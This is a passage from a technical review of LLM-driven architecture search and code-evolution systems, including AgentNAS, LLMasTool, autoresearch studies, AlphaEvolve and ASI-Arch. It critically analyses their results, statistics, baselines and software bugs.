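Centaur's two components both choose values for the same 14 settings. Other systems give the language model and the optimiser different jobs. In *A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization* (2026), the language model proposes a structure and CMA-ES tunes its numerical parameters, so that a good structure does not fail because of badly chosen parameters. On one deceptive test function, this tuning improved the proposals of two language models but did not help a third, whose proposals stayed in the same poor region.

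AgentNAS, the system by Jeong and colleagues, has the language model design the search space and leaves the search to a conventional algorithm. It works in three phases:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposes neural networks with their training recipes, up to 160 in all. Each trains for 30 per cent of its planned length. The system then trains the best eight in full and picks a winner by validation score.
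2. The language model turns the winner into a template with up to 20 slots, each with up to eight interchangeable modules. Some slots are empty by default and can take an extra operation, and one adjusts the learning rate.
3. Regularised evolution, the algorithm that discards its oldest members, tests up to 160 combinations of modules.

Jeong and colleagues ran AgentNAS on 17 small tasks, such as classifying images and recognising hand gestures from muscle signals. It beat the best published result in the comparison on 11 tasks, and the network from phase 1 alone did so on 10. For seven tasks, the language model received only a placeholder name, the shape of the data and the scoring rule. It correctly identified the subject of only one, so memory of published solutions probably doesn't explain the results.

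Phase 3 contributes less. The researchers repeated the whole process with ten seeds on six tasks and tested whether evolution had improved on the phase 1 network.

| Task (lower is better) | After phase 1 | After phase 3 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chesseract: outcome of a chess game, % error | 36.59 | 34.59 | 0.005 |
| Spherical: images projected onto a sphere, % error | 47.42 | 45.21 | 0.014 |
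| CIFARTile: images made of four tiles, % error | 10.34 | 9.09 | 0.042 |
| NinaPro: hand gestures, % error | 8.10 | 8.21 | 0.633 |
| Darcy Flow: fluid flow, relative error × 1,000 | 5.73 | 6.57 | 0.839 |
| Language: identifying a language, % error | 1.64 | 2.10 | 0.862 |

Evolution helped on three tasks and made the average slightly worse on the others. Only the Chesseract result remains statistically significant after a strict correction for running six tests. The main results also came from a single seed, which was lucky for Spherical. Its error with that seed was 38.71 per cent, against an average of 45.21 per cent.

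Phase 3 also adds as many as 160 evaluations, so a fairer test is whether the language model would have done better with them. On several combinations of task and model, switching to evolution after the language model stopped improving gave better results than letting it continue. The language model finds a good design quickly but then levels off, and evolution can test combinations of parts that the language model would not try.

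The search algorithm made little difference, much as in the 2019 studies of architecture search. Random search and evolution each won on three of the six tasks. The search space mattered far more. On CIFARTile, random search reached an error of 11.28 per cent with 160 draws from the language model's space, but 69.10 per cent with 1,000 draws from einspace, a broad space that researchers had defined by hand.

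Jeong and colleagues also checked whether better training recipes explained the gains. They kept the first network the language model proposed and let the model tune only the recipe, again for 160 evaluations. On CIFARTile, this reduced the error from 69.64 to 57.23 per cent, while searching for architecture and recipe together reduced it to 11.20 per cent. Searching for both also did better on four of the other five tasks. The exception was Language, where the first network did better on the test than the one selected after 160 evaluations.

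A weak language model can produce a flawed search space. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B designed good networks in phase 1, but some of its modules for phase 2 were defective, and evolution then improved results on only one of six tasks. Even a search space without defects can contain no better design. For Darcy Flow, every alternative that Sonnet proposed for the most important layers kept the same basic operation. The 17 main runs cost $988 in total, including $220 for the language model.

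### LLMasTool: the language model fills in the details

Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, give the language model a much smaller role. Their system, LLMasTool, collects about 1,400 modules from four public code libraries, using fixed rules rather than a language model. It represents each network as a tree with modules as branches and settings as leaves. An algorithm can then change a setting, swap, insert or delete a module, build a new module from several others, or repeat a type of change that worked before. The changed tree still corresponds to ordinary code.

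For each new network, LLMasTool's algorithm picks the type of change, how much freedom to give the language model, and which parts of the tree or which modules to use. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, makes only the remaining choices. The algorithm picks the type of change by Thompson sampling. It counts how often each type has improved a network, draws a plausible success rate for each type from those counts, and picks the type with the highest rate. Types with few trials have uncertain rates, so they are still sometimes picked. Even a tiny improvement counts as a success, so seed noise produces many false successes. Pooling the counts by type should average out some of this noise.

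LLMasTool started from a standard 32-layer network and kept within a fixed size limit. After 500 candidates, it reached 77.83 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10. NADER, an earlier system in which language models design the changes, reached 76.00 per cent, also after 500 candidates. LLMasTool's 500-candidate result comes from a single run, but three runs with only 100 candidates averaged 76.52 ± 0.28 per cent. Random search scored 71.04 per cent, but in an older, hand-made search space where the best network reaches only 73.51 per cent. LLMasTool's lead over random search therefore shows the value of its wider search space, but is little evidence of how well it searches that space.

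A series of shorter searches on ImageNet-100 provides better evidence on the division of labour. Each search covered 100 networks, each trained for one pass through the data. The starting network scored 24.21 per cent.

| Version of the system | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Language model writes the whole network description as code | 28.62 |
| Language model plans changes to the tree | 33.44 |
| Algorithm plans, language model keeps wide freedom | 34.00 |
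| The same, plus prompts that leave the language model few choices | 36.18 |
| The same, plus repeating successful types of change | 38.86 |
| The same, plus Thompson sampling on grouped choices | 40.78 |

The score rose as the algorithm took over more of the planning. The collected modules contributed as much as any of these steps, since the full system scored 33.21 per cent when it had only basic building blocks. Differences of a point or two could be due to chance, and training for one pass through the data favours networks that learn quickly.

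Yoshimura and colleagues argue from these results that a language model works better as a tool than as an agent. Their evidence supports this for Qwen3-8B, but a stronger model might plan much better. On autoresearch, replacing Qwen 27B with Opus 4.6 improved the code-editing agent's average from 0.9814 to 0.9770, so the best division of labour probably depends on the model.

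## Architecture changes or hyperparameter tuning

Without specific instructions, the agent in Karpathy's autoresearch tends to fall back on tuning hyperparameters. Two studies from March 2026 tried to measure how much of an agent's progress comes from changing a model's architecture. One attributes 81 per cent of the improvement on English text to architecture, and the other attributes 94 per cent of the variation in scores among experiments on dashcam video to it. These percentages measure different things, and both depend on which choices count as architecture.

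### Four conditions on three kinds of data

In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, Wijaya (2026) shrank the autoresearch model to six layers and 8.6 million parameters and ran 3,106 experiments on a single GPU, each with five minutes of training. The experiments used SMILES strings, protein sequences and English web text. SMILES represents a molecule as a string of characters, here with a vocabulary of 37 tokens, and protein sequences use one letter per amino acid. The web text, which had a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens and much longer sequences, was the control.

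Wijaya compared four conditions:

- The full agent, GPT-5.4 running in OpenAI's Codex, could change anything in the training script.
- The tuning-only agent used the same language model and the same loop, but its instructions forbade changes to the structure. It could alter learning rates, batch size, weight decay, the warm-up and the optimiser's own parameters.
- The random condition drew the depth, width, number of attention heads, activation function and attention type from fixed lists, and left all training settings at their defaults.
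- The fixed default was the starting script, which Wijaya ran once.

Each search ran about 100 experiments. The full agent ran five searches on molecules, five on English and three on proteins, while the tuning-only and random conditions had three on each. The table shows the best val_bpb from each search, averaged across searches. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Condition | Molecules | Proteins | English |
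|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed default | 0.5961 | 3.9767 | 1.1528 |
| Random architectures | 0.5914 | 3.9707 | 1.1301 |
| Tuning-only agent | 0.5806 | 3.9761 | 1.1470 |
| Full agent | 0.5858 | 3.9669 | 1.1228 |

With *b* for the average score, Wijaya splits the full agent's improvement into two parts:

$$\underbrace{b_{\text{default}}-b_{\text{agent}}}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{b_{\text{default}}-b_{\text{tuning}}}_{\text{tuning}}+\underbrace{b_{\text{tuning}}-b_{\text{agent}}}_{\text{architecture}}$$

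On English, tuning alone lowers the score by 0.006, from 1.153 to 1.147. The full agent lowers it by a further 0.024, to 1.123. Tuning accounts for 19 per cent of the total improvement of 0.030 (calculated from unrounded scores), and Wijaya attributes the remaining 81 per cent to architecture.

### How tuning can supply 151 per cent of a gain

On molecules, the tuning-only agent gained 0.0155 and the full agent gained about 0.010. The formula divides by the full agent's gain, so tuning's share of that gain is 151 per cent and architecture's is −51 per cent.

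The full agent could make every change that the tuning-only agent made, but it used many of its 100 experiments on structural changes that helped little, which left fewer for tuning the settings. The negative share reflects this use of experiments, not damage to the models from new structures. The full agent's best search reached 0.5808, level with the tuning-only agent, and its worst reached only 0.5918.

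Wijaya's abstract gives p = 0.001 for the tuning-only agent's win on molecules, but that value comes from comparing the tuning-only agent with the default. The difference between the two agents' final scores has a p-value of 0.246 after correction for multiple tests. The tuning-only agent had significantly better scores over the course of the search (p = 0.015). It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that tuning alone was faster on molecules, but less certain that it reached a better final score.

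Other evidence suggests that agents can tune too little when they are free to choose what to change. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) added explicit advice on hyperparameter tuning to AIDE, an agent that searches over versions of a machine-learning program. AIDE's scores improved on most of nine competitions, mainly those where it had left the most room for improvement. Valid runs also rose from 73 out of 90 to all 90, so the advice may have done more than improve the tuning.

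The way a loop judges changes can also affect what an agent proposes. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) followed an agent designing an image-recognition network and found that much of the benefit came from the agent's first hypothesis. The study attributes most of the bias in the agent's proposals to the workflow's evaluation rule, and less of it to caution after bold ideas had failed and attachment to familiar papers. A new structure often needs new settings before it performs well, so a loop that tests each change once and reverts every failure may well favour small adjustments.

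### What the 81 per cent includes

Most of the gain on English did not require an agent. Random architectures averaged 1.130, achieving about three quarters of the full agent's improvement over the default. One of the five agent searches ended at 1.131, worse than all three random searches. The starting model's depth and width were probably a poor fit for five minutes of training on this GPU, so almost any method that could change them would have helped.

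Wijaya counts depth (the number of layers) as architecture, as most researchers would, but Ferreira and colleagues treated depth and the attention pattern as settings. If the tuning-only agent had been allowed to change both, some of the 81 per cent would have been counted as tuning, even though the agents did the same things.

The full agent made changes that were not on the lists random search used. On English, it often had all attention heads share one set of keys and values, the quantities that attention uses to find and pass on information. On molecules, it often replaced the feed-forward part of each layer with a gated version, in which one set of values controls how much of another passes through. Both ideas were already well known in language modelling. They may explain the agent's remaining lead of 0.007 over random architectures on English, but the agent also tuned its settings,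 which the random condition did not do.

The formula's result also depends on the order of measurement. The formula measures the benefit of tuning the old architecture first and assigns everything else to architecture, including any benefit that appears only when architecture and hyperparameters change together. If random architectures are measured first instead, architecture gets about 76 per cent and the rest gets 24. The two orders roughly agree on English, which makes a large role for architecture more credible there.

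Luck also affects the tuning share more than the architecture share. The tuning share comes from comparing the best of about 100 experiments with a single run of the default, so some of it reflects the selection of lucky scores. The architecture share comes from comparing two such best scores, so much of the luck cancels out. Wijaya used the same validation data to guide the searches and to report the results, so no held-out test shows how much of either share would remain on new data.

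The protein result is too fragile to interpret. Wijaya attributes 6 per cent of the improvement to tuning and 94 per cent to architecture, but neither share is statistically significant. One of the three tuning-only searches has a best score of 3.9901, which is worse than the default's 3.9767, even though a loop that found nothing better would have kept the default. If that search is scored as 3.9767 instead, the share of tuning rises from 6 to 51 per cent.

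Based on these results, Wijaya recommends hyperparameter tuning alone for data with a small vocabulary and short sequences, and a full architecture search for data with a large vocabulary and long sequences. Three datasets are weak evidence for such a rule. The English data had both the largest vocabulary and the longest sequences, so the experiments can't separate their effects, and English differs from molecules in many other ways.

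### Five minutes against two hours

Wijaya checked whether five-minute runs are a good proxy for longer ones by training 20 random architectures on molecules for five minutes and again for two hours. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.54. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about three in ten pairs of architectures would be ranked in the opposite order after two hours.

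A correlation of that size is enough to rule out bad designs but not to choose among good ones, as Wijaya acknowledges. The check also covered only molecules, where architecture mattered least. Architectures differed more on English, so short runs might rank them more reliably there, but nobody has tested this.

A lower val_bpb may not lead to better results on chemistry tasks either. Wijaya tested the three best molecule models on three classification tasks, such as predicting whether a compound can enter the brain. The model with the lowest val_bpb did best on average, but the model with the second lowest did worse than the one with the third lowest. Three models are too few to establish a relationship, and the comparison did not include the default model.

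### Do the changes transfer?

The full agent found different architectures for different data. Wijaya described the best model from each of the 13 agent searches by features such as depth, width and attention type. Models for different kinds of data were 1.43 times as far apart as models for the same kind. Random relabelling rarely produced a gap that large (p = 0.004).

Yet the designs worked almost equally well on each other's data. Wijaya counted a change as universal if moving it to another kind of data made the score less than 1 per cent worse, and all 41 changes passed. Wijaya concludes that the designs differed because of the agent's early choices, not because the data required it.

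That conclusion may be right, but the 1 per cent tolerance is too loose to establish it. The full agent's total gain was about 2.6 per cent on English, 1.7 per cent on molecules and 0.25 per cent on proteins, so a change could lose four times the protein gain and still count as universal. The architecture found for proteins was within the tolerance even though it scored 0.80 per cent worse on English than the one found for English, a difference of nearly a third of the English gain.

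Wijaya also reports p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ for the transfer result. This value only rules out the study's own prediction that 35 per cent of changes would be universal, and it depends on the same tolerance. A more informative test would add each change to the default script on the new data and measure whether it still helps.

One transfer result supports Wijaya's view more directly. The protein architecture scored 0.71 per cent better on molecules than the architecture the agent had found for them. The agent's molecule designs were evidently not specially suited to molecules, which fits with how poorly architecture search did there.

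### Ten thousand experiments on dashcam video

In Li's larger study of dashcam collision detection, which appeared in the same month, Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed 10,469 experiments over 27 days. Each proposal was a configuration file that picked one option from a list for each setting, such as the backbone (a pretrained network that turns each frame into numbers) and the encoder (a smaller network that combines the frames over time). The agents wrote no new layers. The score was average precision (AP), which measures how well a model ranks dangerous videos above harmless ones and has a maximum of 1.

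To separate architecture from tuning, Li grouped 838 experiments by their combination of backbone and encoder, which gave 12 groups, and calculated

$$\eta^2=\frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar y_g-\bar y)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

where *y<sub>i</sub>* is the score of one experiment, *ȳ* the average of all scores, and *n<sub>g</sub>* and *ȳ<sub>g</sub>* the size and average of group *g*. The value is 1 if all experiments with the same architecture score the same, and 0 if every architecture has the same average. Li found 0.94 and concluded that architecture explains 94 per cent of the variance.

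The factor that explains most of the variance in scores may offer little further improvement. Suppose half of a set of experiments use a backbone that scores about 0.55 and half use one that scores about 0.90, while tuning moves each score by about 0.02. Architecture then explains about 99 per cent of the variance, but a team that already uses the better backbone can gain only from tuning. Adding experiments with an even worse backbone would raise architecture's share of the variance further.

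In Li's data, all of the 100 best experiments used V-JEPA 2, a backbone pretrained on video, and 92 of the 100 worst used DINOv3, which was pretrained on still images. The best score with V-JEPA 2 was 0.9245, compared with 0.824 for the larger DINOv3 and 0.556 for the smaller one. Among experiments with V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5 per cent of the variance. The 94 per cent is therefore mostly the effect of one choice among six pretrained backbones.

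The agents also decided how many experiments each architecture received and how widely its settings varied. When Li took ten experiments from each group, the share explained by architecture fell to 50 per cent. The agents did not influence a second dataset, from FedEx vehicles, because Li drew its configurations at random. Architecture explained 75 per cent in that dataset, but it had only 31 experiments. About a third of that share was an interaction between backbone and encoder, which so few experiments cannot measure well. A different backbone, SigLIP 2, did best on the FedEx data, so trying several backbones on each new task is worthwhile.

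### Was the winning backbone a discovery?

Li says no human had proposed pairing V-JEPA 2 with Zipformer, an encoder from speech recognition. That may be true of the pair, but V-JEPA 2, the more important component, was already in use. Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *BADAS*, had trained it on the same public collection of 1,500 videos four months before the agents first proposed it. They work at Nexar, which collected the videos.

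The agents tried only image backbones for the first ten days. If V-JEPA 2 was on the list of six from the start, random draws would have reached it after six trials on average.

The experiments by Goldshmidt and colleagues also suggest why tuning looked so unimportant in Li's study. Li's system kept the backbone's weights fixed, stored its output once, and trained only the small network on top. This made each experiment fast but removed some of the most important training choices from the search. When Goldshmidt and colleagues trained the backbone too, AP rose from 0.707 to 0.928. A more elaborate network on top then added only 0.011.

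*Self-Evolving Search Spaces*, a follow-up from orze-ai, reports a similar reversal. Architecture explains 51 per cent of the variance on the Nexar videos and about 15 per cent on UCF-101, a collection of clips of human actions. In a test that trained the system end to end, through a small set of added weights, architecture explained 12 per cent and the learning rate 79 per cent. So whether architecture or tuning matters more depends partly on which parts of the system the search is allowed to train.

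### Four bugs and a jump in the score

Most of the progress over Li's full campaign came from repairs to the software. People found and fixed four faults between 25 and 27 February:

- The evaluator loaded the wrong data splits, so 8,730 experiments had a contaminated test set.
- The training code ignored the setting for focal loss, a loss function that gives hard examples more weight.
- The code always averaged the frames, even when a configuration asked for attention pooling, which learns how much weight each frame gets.
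- The evaluator ran the models in a different mode from the one used in training.

The best score was 0.8478 before the first repair and 0.9245 after the last. Li fits the best score after *N* experiments with the curve *a* − *bN*<sup>−*c*</sup>, so a larger *c* means faster progress. For the whole campaign *c* is 0.34, but for the experiments after the last repair it is only 0.11. At that lower value, doubling the number of experiments closes about 7 per cent of the remaining gap to *a*, instead of 21 per cent. Li accepts that the repairs drove most of the apparent progress.

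A leak of test data usually makes scores too high, so 0.8478 is not a reliable starting point. The counts also conflict, since the 8,730 contaminated experiments and the 3,003 that followed the last repair add up to 11,733, more than the total of 10,469.

A setting that has no effect does more damage than a crash because the records look normal. An experiment labeled "attention pooling" used plain averaging, so an agent comparing the two methods was comparing averaging with itself. Li's system could repair crashes automatically, and 52 of its 64 attempts worked the first time, but a setting that has no effect produces no error message to trigger a repair.

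### Random search from the agents' own pool

Li compared the agents with several versions of random search, using the period after the last repair.

| Method | Best AP after 50 trials | After 100 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, in their actual order | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| Random order, from the agents' experiments | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.994 |
| TPE, from the agents' experiments | 0.987 | 0.991 | 0.995 |
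| Random configurations, trained from scratch | 0.965 | 0.975 | – |

The comparison in which random search and TPE beat the agents tests only the order of the experiments. Both methods chose from the 3,003 configurations that the agents had already proposed, which leaned heavily towards V-JEPA 2, so a random draw could pick one of the agents' last and most refined ideas on its first try. The comparison can't show whether random search would have found such good configurations on its own.

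For a fairer baseline, Li drew 172 configurations at random from the whole search space and trained them from scratch. After 50 trials, the best of these scored 0.965, compared with 0.985 for the agents. After 100 trials, the gap had halved to 0.010.

This comparison also favours the agents because their "first" 50 trials came after thousands of earlier experiments, when the leaderboard in their prompts already showed that V-JEPA 2 worked best. Random search started without this knowledge and used V-JEPA 2 in only about one trial in six. Limiting random search to V-JEPA 2 would show whether the agents contributed more than the choice of backbone. Li also ran the random baseline only once, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

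### Why the scores exceed the best result

Every figure in this comparison is higher than 0.9245, the best result Li reports for the whole campaign. This is probably because the comparison uses validation scores and 0.9245 is a test score. Li scored the experiments by AP on the validation videos, and only the top configurations have test results.

There were only 177 validation videos and 139 test videos. With thousands of experiments compared on the same validation videos, the best score will be partly luck. Li puts the rank correlation between validation and test scores at 0.71. A lead of 0.02 on the validation videos may therefore shrink or disappear on new ones.

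Outside results suggest that even 0.9245 may be optimistic. Goldshmidt and colleagues scored 0.86 on Nexar's much larger test set of 1,344 videos after training on the public videos, and 0.91 after training on 40,000. The follow-up by orze-ai reports 0.727 on the Nexar task for the best model from the agents' search, and 0.906 for a separate model the team deployed. These scores are not strictly comparable with Li's, because Nexar scored its public competition at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds before a collision, and a test that shows more of the final moments would be easier.

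### A setting that changed between saving and running

A fault outside the agent's code can distort a loop, as a much smaller case shows. In an account published by O'Reilly, a user left autoresearch running overnight on a rented GPU. The agent ran 40 experiments, keeping nine and discarding 28, while three crashed. Validation loss improved by 5.9 per cent and memory use fell from 44 to 17 gigabytes. The largest gain came from a smaller batch size.

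Experiments 30 to 38 produced nothing worth keeping, so the user read the logs. A linter, a program that checks code for errors and style, had been changing one learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 whenever the agent saved the file. The agent checked the version it had committed to git, where the value was still 0.5, and never looked at the file that ran.

The user estimates that the fault wasted about four hours, which must include time between runs, because 40 five-minute runs take only three hours and twenty minutes. The linter may not have caused the plateau, since loops often stall once they have found the easy gains, and the account describes no rerun with the correct value. But the records were wrong either way. If the champion had run at 0.5 and its challengers ran at 0.3, each challenger differed from the champion in two ways, and the loop recorded the result as the effect of only one.

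Repeating an experiment with new random seeds would not have exposed this fault, because every repeat would have used the same wrong value. The user plans to check the file's integrity before each run. Li recommends automated tests to check that each configuration takes effect, which would also catch a setting that reaches the code intact but does nothing. A simple test runs the same script twice, with the same seed but two very different values of a setting, and stops the loop if the scores are identical.

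## AlphaEvolve, ASI-Arch and simpler baselines

Autoresearch keeps only the best version so far and builds every proposal on it, so a lucky score or a dead-end idea can stall the search. Other loops keep a population of programs, as regularised evolution did with 100 architectures, and use a language model to write new versions of them. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known example, and ASI-Arch applies a similar method to neural architectures. It is less clear how much the evolutionary method contributes. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found that much simpler ways of sampling programs from a language model did about as well on several kinds of task.

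### From single functions to whole programs

In each round, a population search draws a few stored programs, usually favouring those with good scores, and gives them to a language model to write a new version. The evaluator scores the result, and the loop stores it with the others. A program that scores a little below the best can therefore still lead to a later success, but the loop also uses trials on programs that don't lead to improvements.

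Two systems from 2023 used language models in this way. In *EvoPrompting*, the language model wrote the code for neural networks, and the evaluator trained each network to score it. Google DeepMind's FunSearch searched for mathematical constructions by evolving a single Python function of up to 20 lines. It drew millions of samples from small language models, and each test had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor.

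AlphaEvolve, its successor, can edit hundreds of lines across a whole file in any programming language. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025) report that it needs only thousands of samples and that a test can run for hours on specialised chips.

### One round of AlphaEvolve

The user provides a description of the problem, an evaluator and a starting program, with comments marking the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. Each round then has four steps:

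1. AlphaEvolve draws a parent program from its database, along with several others as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores, the instructions and any background material, such as papers. A language model can also suggest better instructions, which evolve in a separate database.
3. A Gemini model proposes edits to the parent, each giving a passage to find and the text to replace it. In the original version, the faster Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied many ideas and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones.
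4. The evaluator runs the edited program, and promising programs go into the database with their scores.

AlphaEvolve's database combines two older methods for keeping a population of programs varied. The first, MAP-Elites, groups programs by features and keeps the best in each group. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing on encrypted data, gives program length and code complexity as examples of features. Grouping by length means a short program does not have to beat a long one to survive. The second method divides the population into "islands" that evolve mostly separately, which stops one early success from taking over the whole population.

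Evaluation can work as a cascade. Each new program first runs on small, easy tests, and only those that do well go on to harder ones. This saves a lot of computing time when a full evaluation takes as much as 100 hours of it.

The mathematical results are the easiest to trust because anyone can check them exactly. Seed noise can affect whether a search finds a result, but not whether the result is valid. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method. Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they can't be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. On a set of more than 50 open problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in about 20 per cent.

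### Scheduling, a Gemini kernel and a chip circuit

Google's data centres run a scheduler named Borg, which assigns computing jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of processor capacity while it still has free memory, that memory goes to waste. AlphaEvolve evolved a formula for ranking the machines that could take a job:

$$\text{score}=-\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here *c* is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* is the share of its free memory. The last two terms favour machines where the two shares are similar. A machine scores −3 if the job would take half of its free processor capacity and half of its free memory, but −5.25 if the job would take 80 per cent of the processor capacity and 20 per cent of the memory. Borg would therefore choose the first machine, other things being equal.

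The search used a simulator based on past workloads, and the researchers then tested the formula on recent workloads not used in the search. Google deployed the formula across all its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise go to waste. By May 2025 it had been in use for over a year, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). This is the best-supported of the three results because the formula was tested on held-out workloads and its effect was measured after deployment.

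The second target was a kernel (a small program that runs directly on an accelerator chip) that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve improved the rule for cutting large matrices into blocks. It timed each candidate rule on real chips, using half of a collection of matrix sizes for the search and the other half for testing. The kernel ran 23 per cent faster on average with the new rule than with the experts' rule, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1 per cent. Google deployed this change too. Novikov and colleagues report only a single average speed-up, so readers cannot compare the speed-up on the matrix sizes used in the search with that on the held-out sizes.

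The third result is much weaker evidence of a practical gain. AlphaEvolve rewrote the description of part of an arithmetic circuit in Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), removing unnecessary bits to save area and power. Chip designers checked that the circuit still worked and included the change in an upcoming TPU. However, the software that turns these descriptions into circuits had independently found the same improvement, so AlphaEvolve's change may not improve the finished chip. Novikov and colleagues publish no figure for the area or power saved.

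### Reports from 2026

Google Cloud began offering AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025). According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026), engineers now use it regularly in TPU design. It also reduced by 20 per cent the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes for each storage request, and took two days to find better rules for managing cached data, where earlier efforts had taken months. Among the customers, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models.

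These results show how widely people use AlphaEvolve, but they give little evidence of how reliably it works. Google DeepMind selected the successes, did not say how many attempts failed, and gave few details of the baselines. Klarna's model, for example, may have had inefficiencies that any careful engineer or agent would have found.

The human work is also easy to underestimate. In 2025, Google DeepMind said that most of its mathematical experiments took only hours to set up. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months refining their problem descriptions and scoring rules, because they discovered hidden constraints only when they saw AlphaEvolve's output.

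### ASI-Arch: evolving linear attention

ASI-Arch applies population search to the structure of language models. With ordinary attention, computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention stores earlier information in a memory of fixed size, so computation grows in proportion to the length. The search starts from DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that updates this memory by correcting its errors. Gated DeltaNet, a later human design, also controls how quickly the memory fades.

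In *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025) divide the work among three agents. The Researcher takes one of the ten best designs as the parent and four from ranks 11 to 50 as examples, then writes a new design and its code. The Engineer trains the model and uses the error log to repair the code if it crashes. The Analyst compares the result with closely related designs and looks up relevant lessons in a library drawn from nearly 100 papers.

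A design's fitness is the average of its improvement in training loss, its improvement on benchmarks, and a separate language model's rating of qualities such as novelty and complexity. Liu and colleagues added the rating to discourage designs that merely raise the scores, but a language model can overrate a design that has a persuasive description.

ASI-Arch tested 1,773 designs at 20 million parameters, which took about 10,000 GPU hours. Of these, 1,350 beat DeltaNet on both loss and benchmarks. After removing designs that were too complex or too large, Liu and colleagues trained about 400 at 340 million parameters, using another 10,000 GPU hours. They describe 106 of those as state of the art. They then trained five of the best on 15 billion tokens, 15 times as much text as before.

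### How large are the gains?

The five finalists averaged between 48.18 and 48.51 per cent on eight tests. Mamba2, the best of the three human designs, averaged 47.84 per cent, followed by Gated DeltaNet at 47.32 and DeltaNet at 46.54. The finalists led Mamba2 by 0.34 to 0.67 percentage points, and Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs or margins of error. A single test can change the order, since DeltaNet would be slightly ahead of Gated DeltaNet without BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

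The search had also used seven of these eight tests to choose designs, but the finalists did better than all three human designs on LAMBADA, the one it had not used, and on predicting Wikipedia text. This makes it less likely that they were merely overfitted to the benchmarks, but it does not rule out lucky training runs.

The scores from the first stage are too noisy to separate most designs. Each of the seven tests used only 500 questions, so the sampling error of an average score is about 0.8 percentage points. One of the 106 designs beat Gated DeltaNet by 0.03 points, which is one question out of 3,500. Another, SpectralContextMixer, did worse than DeltaNet on both loss and benchmarks at this stage, so it should not have passed the published filter.

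Training loss provides better evidence. At 340 million parameters, many of the 106 designs had a loss 0.04 to 0.07 below Gated DeltaNet's, while Thomas had measured seed noise of about 0.019 in a smaller model. Some of the designs probably do achieve lower loss. But they are the best of about 400, and they add convolutions and gates to DeltaNet, so extra capacity may explain part of the gain.

The comparison also leaves out the most informative baseline, which is to ask the same language model for 1,773 variations on DeltaNet without the database or the Analyst. This would have shown how much the evolutionary search added. DeltaNet alone was not difficult to beat, since about three in four designs did so in the first stage.

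### The scaling law and the claim of novelty

Liu and colleagues plotted the total number of state-of-the-art designs against computing time and got nearly a straight line, which they call the first scaling law for scientific discovery. But a process that learns nothing would also produce roughly a straight line. If every proposal has the same chance of beating a fixed baseline, twice as many proposals will produce about twice as many successes. A more useful chart would plot the best score, confirmed on new seeds, against computing time.

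The paper's title refers to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which became famous for a move that surprised human experts. The designs look less surprising, since most combine familiar parts, such as short and long convolutions and a direct path for the input, with a gate that sets how much each contributes. The system checks a proposal's novelty only against its own earlier ideas, so a design that passes may not be new to the field. Recombining known parts can still be useful, as autoresearch's borrowed mechanisms were for nanochat, but it does not support the claim of "genuine scientific superintelligence".

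*ASI-Evolve* (2026) appears to describe the same 1,773-round search but makes a more modest claim. It reports that 105 designs surpassed DeltaNet and does not call them state of the art when giving that count.

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a later search that evaluated 63 candidates and focused on the best one, comparing it with three strong designs, including GDN2. The new design builds on GDN2 by adding a second, simpler memory that holds the same context for every query. It updates this memory first, and the main memory then learns only the remaining error. The design remained effective at about 1.3 billion parameters, a larger scale than the search had used. Its mechanism is also specific enough for other researchers to test separately.

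### Two simple baselines

Gideoni and colleagues tested whether population searches need to be so elaborate. Their first baseline, independent sampling, sends the same prompt to a language model many times and keeps the best program. The second, conditioned sampling, works in generations. For the mathematical problems, the model wrote 20 programs in each generation. From the second generation on, it did so after seeing three randomly chosen programs that had run successfully, and the process restarted after ten generations. Neither baseline selects programs by score until the final choice.

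They compared these baselines with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, and with systems designed for particular tasks.

| Task | Budget for each method | Compared with | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical problems | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 2 better, 2 equal, 5 worse | 4 better, 2 equal, 3 worse |
| 10 Kaggle competitions | 24 hours each | AIDE | 2 better, 8 worse | 6 better, 4 worse |
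| 10 optimisation problems from ALE-Bench | 50 programs each | ShinkaEvolve | 8 better | 8 better |

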